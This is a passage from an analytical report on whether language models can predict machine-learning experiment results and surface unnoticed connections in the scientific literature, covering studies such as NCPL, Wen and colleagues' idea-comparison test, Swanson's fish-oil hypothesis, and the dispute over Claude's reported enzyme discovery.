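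In another experiment, the researchers trained 72 small models and changed the code in half of them so that part of the network stopped learning after step 150. The change took effect after the first 20% of the run, so the visible part of the curve did not show its effect. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116.

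That is impressively close, and nobody had published these runs. But most engineers would also guess that freezing part of a network early makes it worse, and the experiment didn't include any engineers for comparison. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare NCPL with people either, so it is unknown whether either team's models predict training runs better than an experienced researcher would.

### How many runs would be enough?

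Zhang and colleagues call NCPL a proof of concept, but they expect later versions to learn from far more runs than any researcher sees. Someone looking at fifteen logs each working day would finish all 3,225 in about a year, and the teams behind the two projects had presumably studied their own results in detail.

The logs also cover a narrow range of experiments. The runs use only two collections of training text, and most settings take only a few values. Some of AdamW's settings hardly vary, so NCPL can learn almost nothing about them. None of the models uses a mixture of experts, a common design in which only part of the network processes each token.

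Public data can fill some of these gaps, but probably not enough to reach the intended numbers. Zhao and colleagues began with 17,805 public records and had 3,024 left after removing those that were unusable, low in quality or related to their test runs. Adding other sources brought their largest training collection to 9,112 runs, about three times as many as NCPL had.

Increasing the 2-billion-parameter model's collection from 918 runs to 8,727 hardly changed its skill on the main pretraining and fine-tuning tests, but raised it from 0.68 to 0.81 on runs from sources that the researchers had kept out of training. In separate tests, training on Marin alone gave worse results than training on a mixture of sources. This comparison, which the NCPL paper lacks, suggests that variety helps more than extra runs of the same kind.

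The added runs did not help with reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for its answers instead of on text. Nearly all of them were pretraining runs, and a larger, 9-billion-parameter version of the model got worse at predicting rewards as the collection grew. No method could reliably predict that a run was about to fail. A company that kept every log, including from failed runs, would have much better data for both problems than anyone can collect from public logs.

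## Predicting which machine-learning idea will work better

Run logs describe experiments as lists of settings, so a model trained on them can compare two learning rates but not two ideas that have few settings in common. Researchers often choose between ideas, and papers report the results of thousands of such comparisons. In work presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Wen and colleagues trained a model on earlier comparisons and tested it on later ones. This is the most direct test so far of whether a model can learn a researcher's intuition from the literature.

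### How the test works

One example from Wen and colleagues compares two jailbreaking methods, which are ways of getting a chatbot to break its own rules. The model receives a description of each method and of the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers ran both on, then predicts which method did better. The winner is the idea that did better on more benchmarks. Wen and colleagues left out ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

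The researchers had a language model extract the pairs from conference papers on language, vision, robotics and general machine learning. Papers often describe rival methods briefly and sometimes unfairly, so the language model based its description of each rival on the paper that introduced it. This gave 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers and earned bonuses for catching one another's mistakes. The most common mistake was to treat a higher score as better on a benchmark where lower is better. Over four rounds of checking, the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%.

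The system also searches for related older papers and summarises them before answering. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model behind the system, scored 42.0% on 600 test pairs with no papers, 38.8% with only abstracts, and 53.0% with summaries of whole papers. Abstracts leave out most of the detailed comparisons, and they biased the model towards older ideas.

Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's score on the full test from 51.4% to 77.0%. With 1,585 pairs, the standard error is about one percentage point, so the gain is far too large to be due to chance.

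### Why 50% isn't quite chance

Language models often favour whichever option comes first. To guard against this, Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right idea both times. Let c be the share of pairs on which a model picks the same idea in both orders, and q the share of those picks that are right. Then

score = c × q.

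A model that makes a new random guess each time gives the same answer both times on half the pairs and is right on half of those, so it scores 25%. A model that guesses once per pair and repeats that guess scores 50%.

Wen and colleagues say that models without fine-tuning did no better than random guessing, but this is only true compared with the second kind of guesser. They don't report how often the order of the ideas changed GPT-4.1's answer. As a rough guide, *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) found that eight newer models switched answers on 12.5% to 28.7% of pairs in a similar test. If GPT-4.1 switched that often, it was right on 59% to 72% of the pairs it answered consistently. Some of the improvement to 77% may therefore have come from learning to ignore the order, and the model may have known more about research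 ideas before fine-tuning than its score suggests.

The rule didn't apply to the human experts, who answered each pair once and would have scored 50% by guessing, so the comparison puts the system at a disadvantage. Trehan and Chopra chose not to compare their human participants directly with the models because those participants also saw only one order.

### What 6,000 pairs can teach

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the same pairs raised its score only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so most of the better system's ability must come from what GPT-4.1 learned in pretraining. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 benefits both from better reasoning and from training on more recent papers, since GPT-3.5's training data ends in September 2021.

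Each outcome records which of two ideas won, which is at most one bit of information. All 6,000 outcomes together therefore hold at most 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes, about as much as 120 words of plain text. That is far too little to contain an understanding of machine learning, but it is plenty to teach a model which of the many things it has already learned about two methods are useful for predicting the winner.

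That much data would also be more than enough to teach the model a shortcut. To investigate, one could train on 100 pairs, then 500, then 2,000, and see how quickly the score rises. If a few hundred pairs were enough, the model would probably be learning a fairly simple rule, which might be sound or might be a shortcut. Wen and colleagues report results only for the full set.

### Picking the paper's own method

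The most obvious shortcut is to pick the idea that the paper itself proposed. Researchers usually publish a new method only when it beats its rivals, so a model that could identify the paper's own method would score well without having learned anything about why methods work. This wouldn't help a researcher choose between two ideas of her own.

The best evidence against this is the check described in the first section, in which the system did about as well when the older idea had won. A model that always picked the paper's own method should have failed on those pairs. But many of them probably compare two rivals of that method, since authors rarely report losing to an older method on most benchmarks. The shortcut doesn't apply to a pair of rivals, so the model could do well on these and still rely on the shortcut everywhere else. Good results there show that the model has learned something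 more, but not how much of the 77% depends on the shortcut. A separate score for pairs of rivals would help, but the paper doesn't give one.

Wen and colleagues also argue that GPT-3.5's poor result rules out trivial shortcuts, because a model that capable would have found them. The argument is less convincing for a shortcut based on familiarity. In many test pairs, GPT-4.1's training data probably covered one idea but not the other, and the unfamiliar one was likely to be the paper's own. GPT-3.5's training data ended almost three years earlier, so both ideas would usually be new to it. It would therefore gain much less from the same training, as it did. Testing only pairs in which both ideas appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended would remove most of this cue.

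The researchers looked for shortcuts they hadn't thought of by showing a language model a small group of ideas the system had preferred and a small group it had rejected, then asking how the groups differed. They did this 500 times and kept 289 of the suggested differences, such as "more focused on specific domains". For each difference, they compared the system's accuracy when the winning idea had more of that feature with its accuracy when the winning idea had less.

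Averaged over all 289 features, the system scored 81.3% on pairs where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% on pairs where it didn't. It was least accurate when the winner was the less specialised or less elaborate idea. For example, it scored 80.6% on pairs where the more domain-specific idea had won, but 62.0% where that idea had lost. So the system relies on surface features to some extent, but if it had relied on any one of them alone, it would have been wrong on nearly all the pairs where that feature didn't point to the winner.

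### Twenty-five researchers and 45 pairs

For the human comparison, Wen and colleagues recruited five researchers for each of five topics in language processing, such as reasoning and AI agents. About two-thirds had published on their topic. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each pair and explained each choice. The table adds 95% confidence intervals to the results in the first section.

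| | Right out of 45 | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned system | 29 | 64.4% | 50–77% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 | 60.0% | 46–73% |
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% | 35–63% |

The intervals all overlap. Since everyone answered the same pairs, a better comparison uses only the pairs that one side got right and the other got wrong. If the system's successes were independent of the panel's, there would be about 23 such pairs, with the system right on 15 and the panel on 8. A fair coin tossed 23 times gives 15 or more heads about one time in ten. The result favours the system, but it's weak evidence for the "large margin" the researchers claim.

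The difference between the system and the best experts is even smaller. If their successes were also unrelated, reliably detecting a true difference of 4.4 percentage points would take about 1,900 pairs, which is more than the whole test set contains. At nine minutes a pair, each expert would need over 280 hours.

The panel may also be easy to beat. Each expert agreed with the panel's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with how often reviewers agree about conference papers. But each expert's own vote helps decide the majority, so even five people tossing coins would each agree with their majority about 69% of the time. The experts apparently had little common knowledge about these pairs that a vote could draw on. The pairs were also harder for the system, which scored 64% on them and 77% overall.

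The experts also had no practice. The system had trained on 6,000 answered examples of this kind of question, and it did far worse without them. A fairer test would first give the experts a few hundred past pairs with the answers. They might learn, for instance, that they overrate mathematical ideas. Wen and colleagues found that the experts often chose the more mathematical idea when it was the worse one, a mistake the system mostly avoided.

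### Ideas that nobody had published

A small second test used 35 ideas that had never appeared online, all proposals for new ways of prompting language models. An AI system wrote about half of them, and researchers wrote the rest. Other researchers then implemented the ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each. This work was apparently part of the same project as *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, in which 43 experts each spent over 100 hours implementing an idea from a person or a model. Wen and colleagues paired each new idea with the existing method it was meant to beat, and had 33 pairs left after removing ties.

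The system got 21 of the 33 pairs right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. It would also help to know how many of the new ideas beat the existing method. If about two-thirds of them failed, always predicting failure would do as well as the system, and so would always predicting success if about two-thirds succeeded.

If the system's true accuracy is 63.6%, a larger test of this kind would need about 80 pairs to have a good chance of showing that the system does better than guessing. At 103 hours an idea, that is more than 8,000 hours of expert work.

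### A smaller model and 11,488 pairs from leaderboards

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, all the good results came from one large commercial model. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got a similar score from a model that fits on a single graphics card, in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. Their data came from Papers with Code, a now-closed website with leaderboards that ranked methods by their results on each benchmark. They formed 11,488 pairs of methods from 724 leaderboards, used 10,619 for training and tested on the remaining 869. Each comparison was on a single benchmark, rather than decided by a vote over several.

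Mule and colleagues used the same both-orders rule and correctly give the chance level as 25%. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 20% to 25% before fine-tuning and 77.1% after fine-tuning on outcomes alone. GPT-5, which had no special training for the task, scored 61.1%.

This design largely avoids the problem of the paper's own method, because most methods on a leaderboard come from different papers and each was its own paper's proposal. It also provides more evidence about pretraining. Meta's Llama 3.1, a slightly older model of the same size, reached only 56.5% after training on the same pairs. A model apparently doesn't have to be large to learn this task, but it does need suitable pretraining.

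The 77.1% figure has problems too. The test methods date from the same years as the training methods, and Qwen3's pretraining data may have included the leaderboards. If so, fine-tuning could have taught the model to recall old rankings as well as to judge ideas. The pairs also overlap, so the 869 pairs provide less evidence than 869 independent pairs would. For example, a leaderboard with six test methods gives up to 15 pairs, and a model that identifies the best method gets all five pairs containing that method right.

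Leaderboards also mix methods from different eras. A person who knows roughly when each technique came into use can often guess the winner, and nearly all the trained models favoured newer methods on the pairs with the largest differences. GPT-5 scored 56% on those pairs, which should be the easiest, and 62% on the hardest. There were only 91 of the easy pairs, so this may be chance, but it could also mean that the trained models learned peculiarities of this dataset that GPT-5 could not have learned.

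Mule and colleagues ran two tests that address some of these worries. One used 705 pairs from papers published in 2024 or later, on subjects other than language, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The version trained on bare outcomes dropped to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's 46.0%. That is better than guessing anew each time a pair is shown, but worse than guessing once per pair and keeping that answer. Because both the dates and the subjects were different, it's unclear which caused the drop.

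The other test used the pairs collected by Wen and colleagues. Without training on that dataset or searching for papers, the same version scored 63.4% and the best of Mule's models scored 67.5%. The more relevant comparison is with the 77.0% that GPT-4.1 scored after fine-tuning, though Mule and colleagues compare their result with the 51.4% it scored before. Still, the model kept a good part of its skill on a collection of results quite different from the one it was trained on, which suggests that it learned something general. However, Qwen3 is newer than GPT-4.1's cutoff date and may have been trained on some of the test papers.

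### Can this kind of judgment be put into words?

The score of 77.0% comes from a model that names the winner and writes nothing else. Wen and colleagues also tried to train GPT-4.1 to reason first. For each training pair, they had it write several chains of thought, discarded those that led to the wrong answer, and fine-tuned it on one of the rest. The resulting model scored 48.0%, slightly worse than with no fine-tuning. Having a language model pick the best of the chains that led to the correct answer made no difference (47.8%).

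The experiment doesn't establish that the model's knowledge is tacit, because the filter lets through too much bad reasoning. Even if all the reasoning were worthless and its conclusions amounted to coin tosses, half of the chains would end in the right answer and pass. Training on them would teach the model to write useless arguments and then follow them. Training on chains of reasoning also puts most of the training signal on hundreds of words of argument and very little on the outcome. Wen and colleagues attribute the result to the low quality of the reasoning.

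Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. Their model wrote its own reasoning, then gained three points for a correct answer or lost three for a wrong one. The format of its response could add or subtract up to one more point. Some versions first saw a small set of examples, but otherwise the model got no guidance on what good reasoning looks like. The table compares four versions of Qwen3, the last two of which differ in the details of the learning algorithm.

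| Training | Score on Mule's test | Score on Wen's test | What the model wrote before its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 77.1% | 63.4% | Nothing |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 72.7% | 65.9% | Nothing by the later part of training, or the same few sentences repeatedly when short answers cost points |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 71.4% | 61.8% | Coherent arguments |
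| Examples, then reinforcement learning (Dr. GRPO) | 71.4% | 67.5% | Shorter and shorter arguments, such as that an idea was "more recent" |

These scores are far above 48%, so a model can be trained to write before it answers without ruining its judgment. But its accuracy seems to depend little on what it writes. The version that repeated itself did slightly better on both tests than the one that argued coherently. The version that did best on Wen's pairs sometimes justified its choice by saying one idea was newer, even though the descriptions contained no dates. Most likely, all four versions judge the ideas in much the same way internally, and the text contributes little to their choices.

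One could test whether a model's written reasons are its real reasons by replacing its argument for one idea with an argument for the other and seeing whether its answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the written reasons aren't the real ones. That would be a serious problem for anyone trying to learn from the model, because its arguments would read well without explaining its predictions.

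The 289 features in the search for shortcuts can also be seen as an attempt to describe the system's preferences in words. Descriptions such as "more specialised" are each related to the system's choices but account for only a small part of them. Neither system has yet yielded a rule that a researcher could use.

Written reasoning helps stronger models a little. Mule and colleagues found that GPT-5's score rose from 57.7% to 61.1% when they let it reason for longer. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) reports a clearer effect in three of the newest models. Its measure is R², the share of the variation in a model's predictions that the actual results account for. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. Two weaker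 models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, did not improve.

This fits the idea that reasoning about experiments helps only when it is good enough. But these models also had the program code, and much of the benefit could come from tracing what a change to the code would do. A model that predicts a winner from two short descriptions has less to work out in writing.

### What the newest models can do without special training

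Most of the newer tests use general-purpose models that haven't been fine-tuned on research outcomes. The tests' questions are also slightly different, so the scores aren't comparable with the 77%.

One informal test measured how well models could predict which papers would become influential. The testers took 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models and ranked them by how quickly they had gained citations over 15 months. They then had models choose repeatedly between the core ideas of two papers, and turned the choices into a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally badly, whatever the prompt. When Gemini could read each paper's introduction and methods section, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking. The testers took that correlation as a rough minimum for superhuman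 taste, and concluded that current models don't have superhuman taste.

The testers didn't claim that models have worse taste than people. No researchers took the test, and the testers consider citations a flawed measure, since a paper can collect them because its authors are famous or because it came out first. With 38 papers, chance alone moves a correlation by about 0.16. Training on outcomes seems to help here as well. Another team trained a model on 700,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. The model outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and still worked on papers from a later year.

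Several tests compare models' judgments with those of other researchers instead of with results. Trehan and Chopra asked models which of two directions a project should take next. The project's authors had suggested one, and the other came from a similar paper. The models chose the authors' suggestion regardless of the order of the options on 45.0% to 67.5% of 80 pairs. Picking the direction whose wording was closer to the project's description would have scored 80%, so agreement with the authors is weak evidence of insight. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 12 leading models were too optimistic when judging the methods of 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), expert reviewers compared models' proposals with real papers from the following year, without knowing who had written what. The models' proposals fell furthest behind on expected success.

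Bansal and colleagues had three models propose 288 changes to programs for eight old data-science competitions, half meant to improve the score and half to make it worse, and ran the changes. Five models then predicted each new score. Opus 5.5 did best and was right 82% of the time about whether the score would improve or get worse. Some of that may come from recognising which changes were meant to do harm, although many of them didn't turn out as intended. The models may also have learned about the competitions in training, since they are public and people have discussed them for years.

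All five models are slightly overconfident by the standard of an ideal forecaster, although the researchers say that the models underestimate the size of changes. The researchers fitted a line to Opus 5.5's predictions and found that they rose by only 0.61 for each unit of actual change. A slope below 1 is expected, because a forecaster who is unsure should make cautious predictions. If every prediction were the true average given the available information, the slope would equal R². Opus 5.5's R² is 0.49, so its slope of 0.61 is, if anything, too steep, as are the slopes of the other four models.

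Even a rough ability to choose can save computing time. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) added a selection step to an agent that writes and runs machine-learning programs. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters compared them in pairs and picked one to run. The agent's average score over 20 tasks rose from 0.684 with random picks to 0.711. Running every candidate and keeping the best would have given 0.748, so the model's picks achieved about 40% of the possible gain. Running small trial experiments before each choice raised the score to 0.729. The group chose to rank candidates because models were unreliable at predicting exact scores in early experiments.

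*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked models to predict the exact scores of 1,173 experiments from four research problems. The models could see the results of earlier experiments in the same series. The researchers divided each error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Predicting no change gave an average error of 0.61, while even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21 because of training noise. The best models' errors were about halfway between these two figures, and errors have fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo.

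No people made those predictions, but the main part of *TasteVal* did compare models with people. The comparison was stronger than the one in the 2025 study, where people spent nine minutes on each pair. Jaffe and Sherburn paid 24 experts, many from leading AI companies, to choose experiments for eight research problems. At least two experts worked on each problem, after 4 to 16 hours of paid background reading. Models worked on the same problems with the same computing budget, and a separate AI agent wrote all the code for both the experts and the models, so that only the choice and interpretation of experiments differed.

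The best expert attempt on each problem took an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The problems were small enough for one graphics card and gave quick, reliable scores, which most research at large companies doesn't. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule from two earlier Claude models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance.

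They also had a model search the literature for the techniques behind 540 of the models' final submissions. Most of the efficient runs combined published techniques, and none of the submissions, including those from the human experts, contained an entirely new component. So on these problems, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts by choosing and combining known methods well, rather than by discovering something the field had missed.

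## Connections that a literature contains but nobody has drawn

Published findings can be combined, as published techniques can. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed that combining findings can produce a hypothesis that appears in none of the original papers. He called such hypotheses undiscovered public knowledge. His first example came from medicine.

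### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In people with Raynaud's disease, cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers close up, which cuts off circulation. By the mid-1980s, papers on the disease had linked it to thick blood, to platelets (the cell fragments that form clots) that clump together easily, and to blood vessels that tighten too readily. Other papers reported that fish oil thins the blood and makes platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less likely to tighten. No paper belonged to both groups, neither group mentioned the other, and nobody had cited the two together. Swanson noticed the match by accident and proposed that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients.

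In what became known as the A-B-C scheme, fish oil is A, the changes in the blood are B and the disease is C. One literature links A to B, another links B to C, and the researcher proposes the missing link from A to C. If she already suspects that A affects C, she can look for Bs that both literatures mention. Without a hunch, she can start from A, collect every B that papers connect with it, and then every C that papers connect with those Bs. The Cs that nobody has linked to A are her hypotheses.

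These connections are only hypotheses because the inference can fail. Thick blood may accompany Raynaud's disease without causing it, in which case thinning the blood wouldn't help. The direction of each effect also matters. If fish oil made blood thicker, the papers would contain much the same words, but the sensible conclusion would be that patients should avoid it.

Two years later, doctors at Albany Medical College independently reported a clinical trial. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) gives the full results. The doctors randomly assigned 32 patients to take fish oil or olive oil, then measured how long each patient could stay in the cold before blood stopped flowing to a finger. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31 to 47 minutes. Only patients with the primary form of the condition, which isn't caused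 by another disease, benefited. The doctors had been able to provoke an attack in 20 of these patients at the start. Later, 5 of the 11 on fish oil had none, compared with 1 of the 9 on olive oil. The paper gives a p-value of 0.05 for that comparison, but Fisher's exact test, which is standard for such small counts, gives about 0.16.

Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, presented the trial's first report as support for his method. The report supports his hypothesis, though not strongly. The doctors had also connected fish oil with the disease independently, within two years of Swanson's original paper, since they chose fish oil partly because it improves how blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood.

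In a letter, Henry Small and Eugene Garfield (1989) suggested that many useful connections run through longer chains. For instance, fish oil and Raynaud's disease might be joined through a third group of papers about blood. They recognised that longer chains would mean more hypotheses. If papers link each concept to 100 others, two steps from a starting concept lead to as many as 10,000 candidates, and three steps to as many as a million.

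Most of those candidates would be worthless. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* argues that Swanson's successes depended heavily on his choice of A and C, and that his method is best understood as a way to gather evidence for an existing hunch. That seems true of the fish-oil case. A program that could find good pairs without a hunch would better test whether a literature contains knowledge that a model can extract.

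### Compounds that resemble thermoelectrics

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, built a program, trained it on about 3.3 million abstracts, and used it to look for thermoelectrics, materials that turn a difference in temperature into electricity.

The program, called Word2vec, gives each word a vector, which here is a list of 200 numbers. The numbers start at random, and training adjusts them so that each word's vector helps to predict the words that appear near it. Words that appear in similar company end up with similar vectors. A common measure of how similar two vectors u and v are is the cosine of the angle between them,

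similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Nobody gave the program any chemistry, but the vectors for the elements arranged themselves much as the periodic table does.

The researchers ranked compounds by how close their vectors were to the vector for "thermoelectric", then looked at the highest-ranked ones that no abstract had discussed as thermoelectrics. Such a compound can rank highly because of the other words it appears with. For example, many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides, compounds containing sulphur, selenium or tellurium. If a compound often appears near "chalcogenide", its vector moves closer to the one for "thermoelectric", even if the two words never appear together. In Swanson's terms, the compound is A, "thermoelectric" is C, and the vectors combine the evidence from thousands of Bs.

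To test the rankings, the researchers trained on abstracts up to a given year, took the 50 highest-ranked compounds not yet studied as thermoelectrics, and checked whether later papers studied them as thermoelectrics. They repeated this for 18 cutoff years starting in 2001. On average, a compound from the top 50 was eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied one to be studied as a thermoelectric within five years. CuGaTe₂, one of the best thermoelectrics now known, would have ranked in the top five in 2008, four years before researchers reported it.

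This test is cleaner than most tests of language models, because vectors trained only on old abstracts cannot contain the answers. But the vectors account for only part of the factor of eight. A good thermoelectric is normally a semiconductor, so even a beginner would rule out most metals. Compared with random compounds that have a band gap, the property that separates semiconductors from metals, the top 50 were only three times as likely to be studied. Ruling out metals accounts for the remaining factor of nearly three. Nobody asked chemists of the time for their own lists of 50, so the vectors can't be compared with expert judgment.

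A compound that researchers later study may turn out to be a poor thermoelectric. Tshitoyan and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing their rankings with calculations of the power factor, one of the quantities that determine how good a thermoelectric is. The ten highest-ranked new compounds had an average calculated power factor 2.4 times that of known thermoelectrics. These are computer estimates, not laboratory measurements, but they don't depend on what chemists found interesting. Anubhav Jain, one of the researchers, said in a Berkeley Lab announcement that the method can point to things people should have studied but haven't.

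### A network of concepts from AI papers

In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022), Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues applied the idea of missing links to AI research. They built a network from more than 100,000 papers. Each point in the network is a concept, such as a type of neural network or a task, and two concepts are linked if they appear together in a paper's title or abstract.

A public competition in 2021, Science4Cast, used the network. Valente (2022), an entrant, describes the task in *Link Prediction of Artificial Intelligence Concepts using Low Computational Power*. Competitors received a network of 64,719 concepts based on papers from 1994 to 2017, and had to predict which unlinked pairs would appear together in later papers.

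The score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method ranks a random pair of concepts that later became linked above a random pair that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best entries reached about 0.93.

The most successful methods relied on features chosen by people, such as how many links each concept already had and how many neighbours two concepts shared. Krenn and colleagues were surprised that these methods did better than those that learned everything from the network of concepts. The winning entry fed such features to a combination of decision trees and a neural network designed for networks that change over time.

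A score of 0.93 sounds better than it is. The 64,719 concepts form

64,719 × 64,718 / 2 ≈ 2.1 billion

pairs, nearly all of them unlinked. An AUC of 0.93 means that a correct prediction has, on average, 7% of the wrong ones ranked above it, which is about 147 million pairs. The average is high partly because some links are very hard to foresee, and the top of the list may be much better. But a method can also get a high AUC just by putting obscure concepts at the bottom, since obscure concepts rarely gain links.

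The competition scores programs on predicting what people will study next, not on finding what is true. A pair counts as a success if researchers try the combination, whether or not it works. A valuable combination that nobody thinks of trying counts as a failure, so the competition penalises a program for the kind of discovery that would support the claim in this report. The thermoelectric test has the same defect, apart from the calculated power factors. For AI concepts, the nearest equivalent to those calculations would be to run experiments on highly ranked pairs that nobody went on to study and see how many of the combinations were useful.

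### Why models haven't made more connections

Dwarkesh Patel's question about symptoms and cures concerns much larger models. They were trained on nearly all of these literatures, and he would expect them to make connections like Swanson's. According to Marginal Revolution, he had received no good answers by February 2025.

The experiments on separately learned facts suggest that a model can store two facts without combining them, which may be part of the answer. The essayist Gwern offers two other explanations in *LLM Daydreaming*. First, a model's weights don't change while people use it, so it can't build on what it has just worked out. He compares this to amnesia and knows of no one who made a major discovery while unable to form new memories. Second, a model does nothing until someone gives it a task. People keep thinking in the background during breaks from focused work, and sometimes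 an idea about an old subject comes to them then.

He proposes a loop to supply the missing background thinking. A program picks two facts at random from a store, and a model writes out any interesting connection between them. A second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program adds the best results to the store, where later rounds can combine them with other facts. He argues that pairs are enough because the loop can usually build a useful combination of three facts from a stored combination of two.

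Gwern expects this to be expensive because almost every pair is useless. He guesses that background thinking might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, and few customers would pay for that. But he thinks a company might pay for it anyway and train its next models on the results. Competitors couldn't easily copy those insights by questioning the models, because they wouldn't know what to ask.

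Judging the results may be harder than paying for the search. Suppose 500 of the 50 million pairs among ten thousand findings are worth pursuing, and the second model recognises all of them but also wrongly approves 1% of the rest. It would pass about 500,000 useless ideas, or 1,000 for every good one. The second model would have to be far more accurate before it was practical to test the ideas it approved. Leading models were too optimistic when Ho and colleagues had them judge research proposals.

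The software engineer Sean Goedecke considers whether being unable to do physical experiments explains why models haven't made discoveries, but objects that it doesn't explain the lack of progress in mathematics. AI systems have since produced many new proofs, so that objection no longer holds. The difference between subjects now makes the explanation look more plausible, since a computer can often check a proof but a new cure needs a trial with patients. Goedecke also suggests that nobody has yet built the right software around the models, as programmers have done to help them write code.

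Some replies to Gwern's essay dispute that models have had no insights, and suggest asking whether models have them as often as scientists do. This is a better question, but answering it requires deciding which insights are new, and recent cases show that this is difficult.

### Old solutions to Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025, mathematicians using OpenAI's GPT-5 reported that it had found published solutions to ten problems that the site still marked as open. An OpenAI executive then announced that the model had solved ten unsolved problems. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and the executive withdrew the claim.

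The model was still useful, because a solution can be hard to find if its author used different terminology, proved a more general result or didn't mention Erdős. But each author knew what they had proved, and only the link between the proof and the entry on Bloom's list was missing. This is therefore the library kind of knowledge described in the first section.

In early 2026, Tony Feng and colleagues used Google's Gemini to work through 700 problems marked as open on the Erdős Problems site. They settled 13. Eight already had solutions in the literature, and Gemini produced solutions to the other five that appeared to be new. They concluded that the 13 had been marked as open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without anyone recognising the source.

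These results weaken Patel's objection only a little. They show that a model given a list of questions to work through can find things that specialists have missed. They also show that an apparent discovery is often already in print, as it was for eight of the 13 problems. Mathematics is also an easy case, because mathematicians usually publish their proofs and a proof is recognisable once found.

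### The dispute over a family of viral enzymes

Unpublished knowledge is harder to rule out. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) describes a discovery that Claude made with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. The scientists asked it to search public DNA databases for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They started it with five known examples, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

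Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20 and wrote reports on them. One copy noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats next to the gene for such an enzyme in the DNA of some large viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Claude counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. The enzyme was already known, so the claimed discovery is its combination with the repeats and a partner gene. Anthropic calls the combination ART and doesn't yet know what it does.

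The search resembles Gwern's loop, except that it was limited to a subject. Many copies of a model looked at a large number of items, most of them uninteresting, and passed on a few. The model's weights didn't have to change. The search used about 210 million tokens, or roughly 1,000 for each enzyme. At the same rate, the 50 million pairs in the earlier example would take 250 times as many tokens. So a vague request was enough to start a productive search, but the request limited what Claude had to look through.

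Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same systems for four years and that he first came across the enzymes in 2022. In 2023, a company he had advised filed a patent application that covers some of the enzymes and names him as an inventor. His group, which calls the systems "jumbotrons", says it recognised the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group had not published its results, but Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the systems while using it for his work. The New York Times reviewed messages and other records that seem to show that Claude was extensively involved in his research.

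Mestre found Claude's choice of data especially suspicious. To check whether viruses use the repeats, Claude retrieved data from a 2022 experiment that had recorded the RNA produced during an infection. Mestre's group had analysed the same data a year earlier and had told Claude about it. But there may not be much other public data that could answer the question, and Mestre accepts that coincidences happen.

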